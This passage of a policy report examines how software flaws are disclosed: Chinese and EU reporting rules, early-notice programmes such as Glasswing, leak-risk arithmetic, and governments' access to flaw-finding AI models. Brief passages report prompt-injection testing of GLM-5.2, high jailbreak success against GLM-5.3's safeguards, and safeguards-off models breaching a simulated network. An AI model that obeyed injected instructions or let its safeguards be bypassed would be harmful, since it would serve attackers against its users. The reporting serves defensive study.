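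The industry ministry presented the rules as a way to bring order to how flaws are handled and prevent serious cyber risks, and Beijing regularly denies that it supports hacking. The stated purpose is plausible, since a government that learns of flaws early can also protect its own networks. China can also point out that American agencies keep some flaws secret under the equities process, though the United States has no general law requiring companies to report every flaw in their products to the government within two days. Under China's rules, the state is very likely to see a flaw before users can install a fix, and a company can decide whom to tell on that basis, without proof of an attack.

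### The advice of July 2026

On 15 July, a day after Gold Eagle's launch, five agencies from four countries published advice for software makers and online services. The agencies were CISA and the NSA from the United States, Japan's JPCERT/CC, and the national cybersecurity centres of the Netherlands and Britain. *Policy Pulse* called the advice "soft law", a set of best practices that gives researchers something official to show a company that ignores or threatens them.

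CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that a company first publish a policy telling researchers how to report flaws, what testing it allows, and that it won't sue people who follow the rules in good faith. The company should acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two or three business days, then assess how dangerous the flaw is, write a fix, let the researcher check it, and look for similar mistakes elsewhere in its code. Every flaw, including those the company finds itself, should get a CVE identifier, and customers should be able to read the advisory without logging in. A company without enough staff can ask a national response team to coordinate.

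The agencies recommend no particular disclosure window, but ask companies to set a reasonable one and adjust it with the finder. They warn that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Both warnings are consistent with what happened to PHP, but neither helps a company choose between a short embargo with few participants and a longer one that includes the people who need time to prepare.

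The agencies don't mention AI in their advice, but they do say that a good programme lets a company adjust when the number or quality of reports changes. That is sensible but of little use to a volunteer with forty reports and no staff. The agencies acknowledge that expectations differ for open-source maintainers, but don't say what those expectations should be.

CISA and its partners write that the nationality of a researcher who reports a flaw shouldn't matter, except where sanctions prevent cooperation. On who should get early notice, they say only that a policy should limit knowledge of a flaw to "appropriate parties". A company could therefore follow every recommendation in the document without telling a foreign response team about a flaw before publication.

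The advice is voluntary, so large companies can also ignore it. *Policy Pulse* reported that Cisco had begun that same month to group related flaws under single "umbrella" CVEs, although the agencies had just recommended separate ones. Grouping makes the large number of flaws easier for Cisco and its customers to handle, but it hides how many the company has found.

### One flaw, sold in Europe and China

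Suppose a German company makes a controller for factory machines and sells it throughout the EU, in Kenya, and in China through a local subsidiary. In 2027 an American AI company finds a serious flaw in it and follows Anthropic's new deadlines, which from January 2027 allow 30 days for serious flaws instead of 90. The German company tells its subsidiary at once, because the subsidiary has to prepare the update for Chinese customers.

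| Day | What happens | Who newly knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI company reports the flaw, which starts its 30-day window | The manufacturer and its Chinese subsidiary |
| 2 | China's deadline for a report | The industry ministry, a police centre and CNCERT/CC |
| 18 | The manufacturer learns that attackers have used the flaw against a Polish factory | Nobody |
| 19 | The EU's deadline for an early warning | Germany's response team and ENISA, then the other EU teams |
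| 21 | The EU's deadline for a fuller notification | Nobody, but the same bodies learn more |
| 25 | The manufacturer releases a fix and an advisory | Everyone |
| 39 | The EU's deadline for the final report | Nobody |

The July advice adds no legal deadline. If the manufacturer follows it, the AI company gets an acknowledgement within the first few days and some say in when the details are published. Once the AI company learned of the attack, it would shorten its own window to seven days, so it would publish on about day 25 even without a fix.

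For 17 days, three Chinese state bodies could have known about a flaw in a German product while no European government did. If nobody had detected an attack on the Polish factory, European authorities would have had no right to be told about the flaw before the fix came out. In either case, Kenya's response team would learn of the flaw on day 25, unless somebody chose to warn it earlier.

If the manufacturer had expected a fix by day 22, for example, Germany's team could have delayed the warning to the other EU teams for a few days. Those teams include Poland's, even though the attack took place in Poland.

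The manufacturer could also have decided not to tell its Chinese subsidiary about the flaw. The Chinese rules apply to activity in China, and it isn't clear that they would cover a flaw known only to engineers in Germany. But Chinese factories would then have received their update later than European ones, or received one that the subsidiary had not tested on the local version. Intel faced a similar choice in 2017 about whether to tell Lenovo.

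### How a reporting law can keep a country off a list

Under a reporting law, a flaw disclosed to one recipient reaches several. A finder who tells a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in its product has to assume that at least three state bodies will hear of it within two days, and probably an intelligence agency as well. In the EU, one report can reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each of those 28 bodies had a one percent chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25 percent. Judging by CERT/CC's record, national teams are probably much more careful than that, but the risk still grows with every recipient.

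The European risk is easier to accept because at least one attacker already has the flaw when EU teams receive a report, so secrecy protects users less and a warning is worth more. China's rule spreads knowledge of a flaw while attackers may still be unaware of it, which is when the state gains the most from the information and users have no way to protect themselves.

This is a reasonable ground for giving Chinese companies less notice of flaws in other people's products, as Microsoft has done since 2025. But a legal duty to report flaws is too broad a test by itself, since European manufacturers now have one too. A French antivirus company must report attacks that exploit its own software, but the Act does not make it report a Windows flaw that Microsoft has told it about in confidence. The wording of China's two-day rule doesn't clearly require that either, but the ministry punished Alibaba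 over a flaw in somebody else's software, so a Chinese company can't safely assume the rule covers only its own products.

Exclusion also has drawbacks for the countries that impose it. Chinese AI models are now good enough to find serious flaws, but people who use them in China can't legally share unpublished findings with foreign response teams or coordinators. If a Chinese researcher finds a flaw in a widely used American program, the researcher can tell its maker and is encouraged to tell the Chinese government. A hospital in Kenya or Germany that runs the program has to rely on the American company for a warning.

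## How the programmes decide whom to tell first

Whether a hospital, a hosting company or a national response team hears of a flaw early depends on who is handling it. The main programmes have very different rules:

| Programme | Who decides | Criteria | Detail shared | Head start over the public | Secrecy terms | Public list or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017 | Intel and a few other firms | None published | What each firm needed to build or install fixes | Up to seven months | Silence until 9 January 2018 | Neither |
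| Open-source early-notice lists, as OpenSSF advises | The project's maintainers | Control of many users' systems | Description, affected versions, patch plans, release date | 1 to 30 working days | Embargo | Published entry requirements |
| Microsoft's partner programme | Microsoft | Sells active protection, makes no attack tools; less for firms that must report flaws to a state | Technical details, with attack code for some | 6 hours to 5 days | Nondisclosure agreement | Published criteria |
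| Project Glasswing (model access) | Anthropic, and for a time the US government | None published | A model, not other members' findings | Six months before individuals could apply | Confidential at first, sharing allowed since May | Eleven partners named |
| OpenAI's five-stage plan | Maintainers | Protective role, time needed, ability to keep a secret | What each participant's job requires | Set case by case | Embargo | Published criteria |
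| Gold Eagle | US Treasury and CISA | Vendors, operators and federal agencies | Confirmed findings | Not stated | Existing disclosure rules | Companies not named at launch |
| EU law | The law, though a national team can delay sharing | Product is on sale in the country | Product name at 24 hours, general description at 72 | Until the fix | Need to know | Recipients set by law |
| China's rules | The law | Named state bodies | Technical features and likely harm | From day two until the fix | Nothing unpublished goes abroad, except to the product's provider | Recipients set by law |

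None of the companies has announced a way to appeal to anyone outside the company, so a rejected applicant can only ask again. Even with the more open lists, providers have to ask to join. OpenSSF advises projects to publish their entry requirements, but makes each provider responsible for applying. A hosting company that relies on 300 open-source components would have to find out which of those projects keep a list and apply to each one.

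### Four reasons to tell someone early

The most common criterion is the ability to protect others. A Linux distributor, for example, can protect millions of machines by preparing one package.

Another criterion is exposure, meaning how many people or systems a flaw puts at risk. Anthropic said that a major attack on most of the members it chose in June could affect more than 100 million people. But counting copies of a program can overstate exposure because, as OpenSSF points out, strong network controls protect some users who run the affected software. OpenSSF suggests that a notice explain which settings are vulnerable.

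Trustworthiness includes both the will and the ability to keep a secret. Companies judge it by contracts, past conduct and security.

Companies rarely list political alliance among their published criteria, but governments add it, as the United States did in June when it let only American organisations resume using Mythos 5.

These criteria often favour different recipients. A hospital group may be badly exposed but unable to repair any of its scanners. The security company that filters its traffic may have few vulnerable machines of its own but be able to protect all of the hospital group's machines. Telling the security company first is usually right, as long as the exposed hospitals are among its customers.

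Exposure and trustworthiness are harder to reconcile. Under the EU's rules, a national team with poor security can lose early notice because it might leak the warning. But its country probably also has more vulnerable systems and fewer people to repair them, and so needs the warning more.

Programmes often use political alliance as a substitute for trust, but it is a weak predictor of how a particular organisation will behave. Calif and Chainguard both had good reasons to be inside the PHP embargo, but both published too early, one by mistake and the other on purpose. Nationality matters more when a government can demand details of the flaw, though Intel still needed Lenovo, a Chinese company, to deliver its fixes in 2017.

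### How much risk a longer list adds

In a simple model, the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has the same small chance q of leaking the secret on any given day. The probability that one recipient keeps it for one day is 1 − q, so the probability that all N recipients keep it for T days is (1 − q)^(NT).

If q is 0.0001, each recipient leaks on average once in 10,000 days of keeping a secret. The chance of at least one leak is then:

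| Who knows, and for how long | Recipient-days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 recipients for 30 days | 1,500 | 14% |
| 200 recipients for 30 days | 6,000 | 45% |
| 200 recipients for 3 days | 600 | 6% |
| 20 recipients for 30 days, and 180 more for the last 3 | 1,140 | 11% |

The risk of a leak depends on how many days each organisation knows about a flaw, added up across all of them, so 200 organisations that know for three days pose less risk than 50 that know for a month. Telling organisations gradually, as OpenAI proposes, is therefore much less risky than telling them all at the start.

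Nobody publishes a measured value of q, and the true value could be far from 0.0001. Art Manion of CERT/CC knew of only a few leaks in tens of thousands of cases. If that means three leaks in 20,000 cases, with one organisation keeping each secret for 45 days, the daily leak rate would be about one in 300,000.

The PHP embargo went much worse, with insiders publishing early twice. Even if all of the nearly 100 vendors had known for the full 71 days, that would be about one leak per 3,500 vendor-days. Many vendors joined late, so the true rate was higher. But one embargo that went wrong is a poor basis for an average, and Manion's rate may be too low because he could count only the leaks he knew about. The rate for a large list is probably between Manion's and the PHP rate.

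### When a recipient is worth adding

Suppose a flaw affects a million systems, and 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, are in one small country. If the maintainers tell the country's response team t days before release, the team can have those 1,000 systems protected on release day. But the extra recipient adds a leak risk of about q × t, and a leak would endanger all million systems. Early notice is worthwhile if the share of systems it protects is larger than the risk it adds:

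share of total exposure > q × t

If q is 0.0001 per day, 30 days' notice adds a risk of 0.3 percent. The expected loss is then 3,000 systems and the gain is 1,000, so the country fails the test. With three days' notice, the added risk is 0.03 percent and the expected loss is 300 systems, so the country passes. The expected loss equals the gain at ten days' notice.

The number of organisations already on the list makes little difference to this rule. A longer list makes a leak before release more likely, which reduces the benefit of telling one more recipient and the harm that recipient could do by leaking in the same proportion.

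The rule assumes that an attack does equal harm to every system. Suppose an attack on this country's systems would do five times the usual harm, perhaps because they run its only power grid. The country's share of the total harm would then be about 0.5 percent, and it would pass even at 30 days.

The rule also assumes that notice protects every system the recipient is responsible for. A response team that can only telephone owners will miss many. With three days' notice, the warning is worth the risk only if the team gets at least 300 of the 1,000 systems protected. More time would let it reach more owners but would also raise the chance of a leak.

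Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch, whereas the calculation so far has assumed that everyone else is safe on release day if nobody leaks. A leak does little extra harm to owners who would never have been protected. If half the systems will never be patched, the expected harm from a leak halves and the country's break-even notice rises from 10 days to 20.

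The least realistic assumption is that leaks are independent. Chainguard published early partly because so much was already public. Reporting laws may also require a company to tell several state bodies about a flaw. If four organisations learn of the flaw instead of one, the small country's break-even falls from ten days to two and a half days.

A manufacturer responsible for 5 percent of the vulnerable systems would still pass at 30 days, because telling four organisations would add a risk of only 1.2 percent. This supports telling a company like Lenovo, unless one of the state bodies is much more likely to use the flaw than an ordinary recipient is to leak it.

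### What rediscovery does to the result

An attacker who finds the flaw independently defeats the embargo just as a leak does. If outsiders together have a 1 percent chance of finding it each day, they add as much risk as 100 recipients and have a 26 percent chance of finding it within 30 days. At the RAND study's 2017 estimate of 5.7 percent a year, they would add only about as much risk as one or two recipients.

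Rediscovery hardly changes the rule if early notice helps only on release day, because it reduces the benefit of notice and the harm from a leak together. But a hosting company can install a filter during the embargo, which protects its customers even if an attacker already has the flaw. Rediscovery then makes secrecy less valuable without removing the benefit of early notice. With rediscovery at 1 percent a day, the share of exposure the company needs to qualify for 30 days' notice falls from 0.3 to about 0.22 percent.

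Rediscovery is therefore a reason to tell more of the people who can act at once, and a stronger reason to end the embargo sooner. A June post on the oss-sec mailing list argues that AI makes the many old flaws in large, long-lived projects such as OpenStack much easier to find, so the urgent question is whether maintainers can protect systems faster than attackers rediscover the flaws.

### Rivals on the same list

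The arithmetic leaves out the recipients' commercial interests. Early notice of Meltdown gave the largest cloud companies an advantage over smaller ones. If members can influence who joins an early-notice list, they have a reason to keep rivals out.

The company that controls the list can have a conflict of interest too. Amazon's cloud division was a launch partner in Glasswing, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) inquiry into such deals, says the inquiry found that Amazon's investment was in effect tied to Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic therefore had a financial reason to favour Amazon over smaller cloud companies. There is no evidence that this influenced its choice, and Amazon runs so much of the internet that any sensible list would have included it. The conflict matters more when the case for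 including an investor or customer is less obvious, as with smaller companies.

Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy website ProMarket, argues that Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Members could secure their products while competitors waited, and a joint decision to exclude those competitors could count as an illegal boycott. Singh notes that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members at launch, and that it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. Sharing technical information could also be illegal if it led members to compete less.

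But a Section 1 case needs an agreement. An essay in Lawfare on whether AI companies could lawfully pause their work explains that a company acting alone raises little concern. The boycott argument is weak if Anthropic chose the members by itself, but would be stronger if members had a say. Anthropic did consult existing partners before the June expansion.

An excluded rival could instead accuse Anthropic of abusing a dominant position, but the case would be hard to win, judging by Jing's account of the law on Nvidia's chip sales. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2004, the rival would have to show that Anthropic gave up profitable business and that only a wish to harm competitors could explain that choice. Anthropic can cite security as another reason.

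The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, part of the 2015 threat-sharing law, lets companies exchange threat information and defences for security purposes without breaking competition law. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts. It also doesn't help a company left off a disclosure list, because telling one company about a threat gives no other company a right to the same information.

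The exemption less clearly covers a PHP-style embargo, because competing vendors also agree not to release a repair before a certain day. However, the same law requires recipients to obey lawful limits that the sender sets on the information, such as an embargo. A court would probably accept the embargo if it lasted no longer than the repair required.

These protections may lapse after 11 December 2026, when the stopgap measure keeping them in force expires (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035.

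Companies also lack current guidance on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines at the end of the previous administration. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace them, including on data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, asked for safe harbours, under which the agencies would promise to treat certain kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity as lawful.

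Singh suggests that companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states its view of a planned collaboration. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together on protective equipment. A letter could limit what members share, how long they alone have the model, and what they may use it for. The department could still prosecute later, but a company that asked for a letter would have to explain its list to someone outside the company.

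### Who pays for a leak

An organisation that leaks a flaw is unlikely to pay for the harm that follows. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* shields private companies from lawsuits over sharing or receiving threat information, but only if they follow the 2015 law's rules, which include obeying the sender's limits and guarding the information against unauthorised access. A vendor that breaks an embargo therefore probably loses this protection. But a victim would still have to prove that the attacker learned of the flaw from that vendor. Even Microsoft has not publicly traced the suspected SharePoint leak, so a hospital would have little chance of proving where an attacker learned of a flaw.

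Making every recipient pay the full cost of a leak would also deter smaller groups from joining. A large cloud company could insure itself or absorb the loss, but a volunteer project or an eight-person response team could not. And contracts don't bind people outside the embargo, such as the forum user who spread the PHP news without knowing of any restrictions.

In practice, the penalties for breaking an embargo are public blame and removal from the list. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the foundation made this accusation publicly on release day. Removal is harsher and also hurts the member's customers, who lose early protection because of a decision they had no part in.

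Shorter notice would often be a better punishment. If an organisation's conduct suggests it is ten times as likely to leak as others, the rule for adding recipients would cut its longest worthwhile notice to a tenth. A vendor that had qualified for 30 days would get three days, which is still enough to prepare a package for its customers.

### Maintainers, companies or states

The argument for letting maintainers make the final decision is that they know the code. They can judge when a repair is ready and which hints would reveal the flaw, and volunteer maintainers usually have nothing to sell to the organisations that want early notice. Maintainers can also get outside help. According to OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped PHP's maintainers prepare protections.

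But PHP's team had left the same flaw open for two years, partly because, according to Greig, the few developers who knew the engine well enough were busy with other work. A maintainer like Oracle has far more staff, but it also has customers it might prefer to tell first.

Companies that find flaws with AI deal with hundreds of projects, so they can apply the same criteria to all and pay people to check the recipients. They can also set deadlines that stop a maintainer from delaying indefinitely. *Policy Pulse* reported that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre had endorsed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as "responsible", the first national cyber authority in the EU to do so. However, the endorsement came within a week of the launch and covered who could use the model, not who should be told about the flaws it found.

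The companies that run the programmes also sell their models to some of the organisations they choose between. They can't guarantee any organisation a place, because the American government can overrule them, as the foreign members of Anthropic's programme found in June.

A government can consider harm to people who aren't any company's customers, and voters and courts can hold it to account. A law can also give recipients a right that doesn't depend on whom they know, as EU law does for the EU's national teams. But governments also use flaws to break into computers, and most put their own citizens first. Giving every country whose people use PHP a veto over recipients would soon leave no one on the list.

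The decision about whom to tell first is better divided among several parties. Maintainers should decide when the repair is ready and which details are too revealing to share widely. They shouldn't have to vet response teams during an emergency, so people who don't compete with the applicants should set the membership criteria and choose most of the members beforehand. The finder should keep a disclosure deadline in case the repair stalls.

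Governments should be able to require a report once attackers are using a flaw, but not to remove another country's organisations from the list of early recipients just because of their nationality. A government with evidence that a particular recipient is unsafe can give that evidence to the people who keep the list.

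## What countries lose when they are left out

Suppose a government runs its public websites on PHP and collects taxes with a program that a local firm wrote. If nobody tells its national response team about a PHP flaw before the fix comes out, the team loses time it could have spent finding vulnerable servers and phoning their owners. If the government can't use a model like Claude Mythos, it has no easy way to search the tax program for flaws, and no foreign company has much reason to examine it. The government also has no say in when the PHP fix comes out. And if other governments learn of the PHP flaw earlier, their intelligence agencies could use it to break into the country's ministries.

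A country can suffer any of these losses without the others. For example, it could use a free model to check the tax program but still get no warning that an urgent PHP update is due on Wednesday.

### What Britain found in its own code

Britain's government has had model access since spring 2026 and has published some results. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), run by the science ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre, held weekly hackathons in which teams used AI models to search government code for flaws. GC3's account, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, reports 407 findings from nine government organisations in a month. The teams spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting working time.

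The teams searched only code the government had already published. This code had passed a review before publication, so the teams could send it to AI companies with little further checking. GC3 let each team choose its own method. One ran each program through six AI agents in turn, with each agent questioning the conclusions of the one before, then had a person check the results line by line. Another started with ordinary scanning tools and had AI models look for ways to combine separate weaknesses into one attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for Claude. The models could trace a weakness from one service into another, which GC3 says traditional scanners can't do.

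Departments already knew about some of the 407 flaws and had other protections in place. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that the government had patched hundreds, but GC3 gives no total for repairs. It says that departments fixed every critical weakness and patched the high-risk ones they judged exploitable, and that nobody found signs of an attack using any of the 407. GC3 also doesn't list the models used. It mentions Mythos and GPT-5.5 as recent advances, and at least one department used Claude.

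Paul Chichester of the NCSC said the government was finding flaws "that would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. GC3 did not publish a comparison with people searching the same code without AI, so this is an expert's impression. But the critical flaws were real, and no early-notice list would have warned Britain about them. British departments had written the code for their own services, so outside companies had little reason to search it, while attackers had a reason to search it and could also read it.

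GC3 found that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when the task is well designed. If GC3 is right, a government without Mythos could have found many of the same flaws with a slightly older model and a few skilled people.

### The European Union's wait for Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. At the end of May, Britain's was still the only government outside the United States known to have access, according to the news report *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

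The EU had to ask for access, and at first it made more progress with OpenAI than with Anthropic. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the European Commission offering access to a new model and said the company had begun contacting member states. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, reportedly saying that the invitation had come at short notice.

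On 28 May, Commission officials were due in San Francisco to ask Anthropic for EU access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing. But the two sides still had to agree on security. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source as saying that Europe needed "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access to the model".

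They were still negotiating on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had not yet led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Press reports in early June that ENISA already had the model were therefore premature.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer and may use it only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider, neither did AISI, although its government was the first foreign one to get access.

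Nobody refused the EU outright. The delay came partly from the American order and partly from the need to agree on security terms, which a careful company would require of anyone. But the EU has about 450 million people and regulates the companies it was negotiating with. A small country has much less to bargain with and would probably wait longer.

ENISA's access also doesn't automatically extend to EU member states. The Next Web expected national agencies to want Mythos's findings for themselves, and banks to ask for direct access so that they wouldn't depend on ENISA to pass information on.

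Europeans disagreed about what the June order meant. Nolan wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) that it had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, stressed that the suspension was unilateral and came without notice, and argued in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that reducing digital dependence must become a priority. RUSI, a British defence think tank, had published a commentary on how Britain could minimise its "strategic dependence" on such tools.

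IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem, not to cut off Europe, and that export control, which works by nationality, was probably the only legal tool they had ready. It adds that the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan, which was true for the first two weeks. But when officials relaxed the order, they restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations first, so foreign defenders waited longer, whatever anyone had intended.

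### Old software and missing response teams

A government can have the best AI model available and still be easy to attack. A British review classed 28 percent of systems in central government departments as "legacy technologies" in 2024, up from 26 percent a year earlier, according to PoliticsHome. The share ranged from 10 to 50 percent in the trusts that run public hospitals, and from 10 to 70 percent in police forces. Large companies also struggle to keep up with repairs. In a 2025 study cited in the same article, businesses with more than 1,000 employees had left unfixed an average of 45 percent of the flaws discovered over 12 months.

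Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in a 2025 assessment that AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. It warned in a November 2026 statement, *Cyber chief*, that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. A British hospital with half its systems outdated may be in more danger after a disclosure than a modern hospital in a country that nobody told about the flaw.

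In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counted 139 countries with an active national response team, which leaves more than 50 with no such team to notify about a flaw. Those countries couldn't use a place on an early-notice list until someone built a team.

Old software also makes it hard to measure the harm of exclusion. Suppose attackers broke into more PHP servers in countries that heard nothing before the October release. Those countries might also have had more servers on unsupported versions, and would then have suffered more attacks even with a week's notice. A fair test would compare patching and attacks in countries with similar software, some told early and some not. OpenAI has not named the international partners it informed about PHP, so outsiders can't make that comparison. The argument that exclusion does harm is therefore based on reasoning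 about how disclosure works, without a count of extra attacks.

### Public patches, cloud filters and good practice

When a fix comes out, a ministry in Malawi can download it at the same moment as a bank in New York. Large cloud companies also protect their customers regardless of nationality. If Cloudflare installs a filter for a new flaw, the filter covers both the ministry's website and the bank's, provided both are customers. A country whose public services mostly run on such platforms loses little by hearing about a flaw late, because the platforms have already done much of the preparation.

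But the platform can't protect a server in the ministry's basement, or a copy of the flawed program inside a hospital scanner. The response team has to find those systems and contact the people in charge of them, and a public patch doesn't shorten that work.

Keeping the list short helps excluded countries too, since a leak would endanger them along with everyone else. The risk of a leak is a good reason not to tell 190 governments a month in advance, but telling a competent team three days in advance adds very little to that risk.

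The most serious objection is that recent attacks using AI agents did not rely on new weaknesses, according to the NCSC. On 24 November 2026 the agency reported a "marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes it as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel" and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers used agents to search quickly and without pause for things like a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. The agents' activity was also conspicuous, so a defender who was watching could notice it.

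If other countries face the same kind of attack, a government with little money should retire unsupported systems and close forgotten access points before it lobbies to join a list of those told about flaws early. Neither step requires secret information.

The NCSC was describing attacks it had already seen, however. A week later it gave a more urgent warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by an AISI test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

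The simulated network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC therefore cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks, and it now tells organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours.

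That advice makes early notice more valuable. An organisation that needs a day to find out whether it runs PHP can't patch it in hours, but it can have staff ready if its national response team has warned it in advance. Early notice matters for the few flaws that attackers use on the first day, and a national response team has to prepare for those. It makes little difference for most flaws, because attackers take weeks or months to use them, if they ever do.

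### Can an open-weight model replace Mythos?

A government without access to Mythos can download an open-weight model that comes close to matching it. Anyone can copy, run and change the parameters, or weights, of such a model. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use it at first, and Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks. The public had the weights within five months of the launch of Mythos Preview, at about the same time as ENISA got Mythos 5 through an official invitation.

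GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at using them, and finding them is more important for a government that wants to check its own tax program. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8 for Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 78 for Mythos 5. Its attack results were closer to those of the older Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that in Anthropic's tests, the model built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

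The delay before open models catch up has been fairly short. AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It cautioned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, that the trend might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to matching that jump. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

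An open model gives a government some advantages that Mythos does not. No foreign government can switch off a copy that is already running on a ministry's own computers. The ministry can search secret code without sending it abroad, whereas GC3's first hackathons were limited to public code. An open model also costs less to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2, the previous version, and $85 with the Claude models used for comparison.

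Some governments will hesitate to run a Chinese model on sensitive code. One danger is that an attacker could take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The American testing centre CAISI tried publicly available attacks of this kind on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more resistant to them than other open models, though it could still be unsafe in other ways.

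Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). The security firm AISLE said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

An excluded government lacks a model only temporarily, but attackers get the open model on the same day it does. In Anthropic's analysis of the open model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has a commercial interest in this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

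Glasswing members had almost five months to search their software before a comparable model was free to everyone. A government outside the programme got access to GLM-5.3 at the same time as attackers. The practical harm is still uncertain. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, as saying that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. In November the NCSC listed "cheap, capable open models" among the things driving the rise in attacks, but did not name any.

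The pattern is also likely to repeat. The NCSC expects open models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027. Until then, organisations with access to the strongest closed models have another head start, and for a few more months everyone else depends on what those organisations choose to share.

Z.ai argued that tools for defence should reach small teams as well as a few large ones. A small team can now get such a tool, but it still needs people to use it. GC3 found that AI agents produced suspected flaws much faster than people could check them, and that badly planned searches added to the work of already busy security staff. An eight-person response team using GLM-5.3 could have hundreds of suspected flaws in its country's tax software by the end of a week and nobody free to confirm them.

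### The hour of release

No publication time falls within working hours on a working day in every country. PHP's maintainers published their fix at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, which was the middle of the working day in Europe and the morning in New York, but 16:40 in Nairobi, 22:40 in Tokyo and 02:40 the next morning in Wellington. The leak a day earlier had reached Kenya in the early evening of a public holiday.

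Even if the country had been on the list, the maintainers would probably not have changed the release time for it, because so many vendors were already preparing for that release. But its response team could have arranged a night shift if it had known the hour, so most of what a country loses in this case is warning time.

Influence matters more for deciding which versions to repair. A country with many websites on PHP versions that the project didn't repair had a strong reason to ask for another patch, or offer to pay for one, while the developers still remembered the problem well. After the release, it could only ask developers who were exhausted and had moved on to other reports. Public patches don't make up for this, because the patch the country needs may not exist. A free model only partly makes up for it, because models still often get fixes for complicated flaws wrong.

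### What other governments may know

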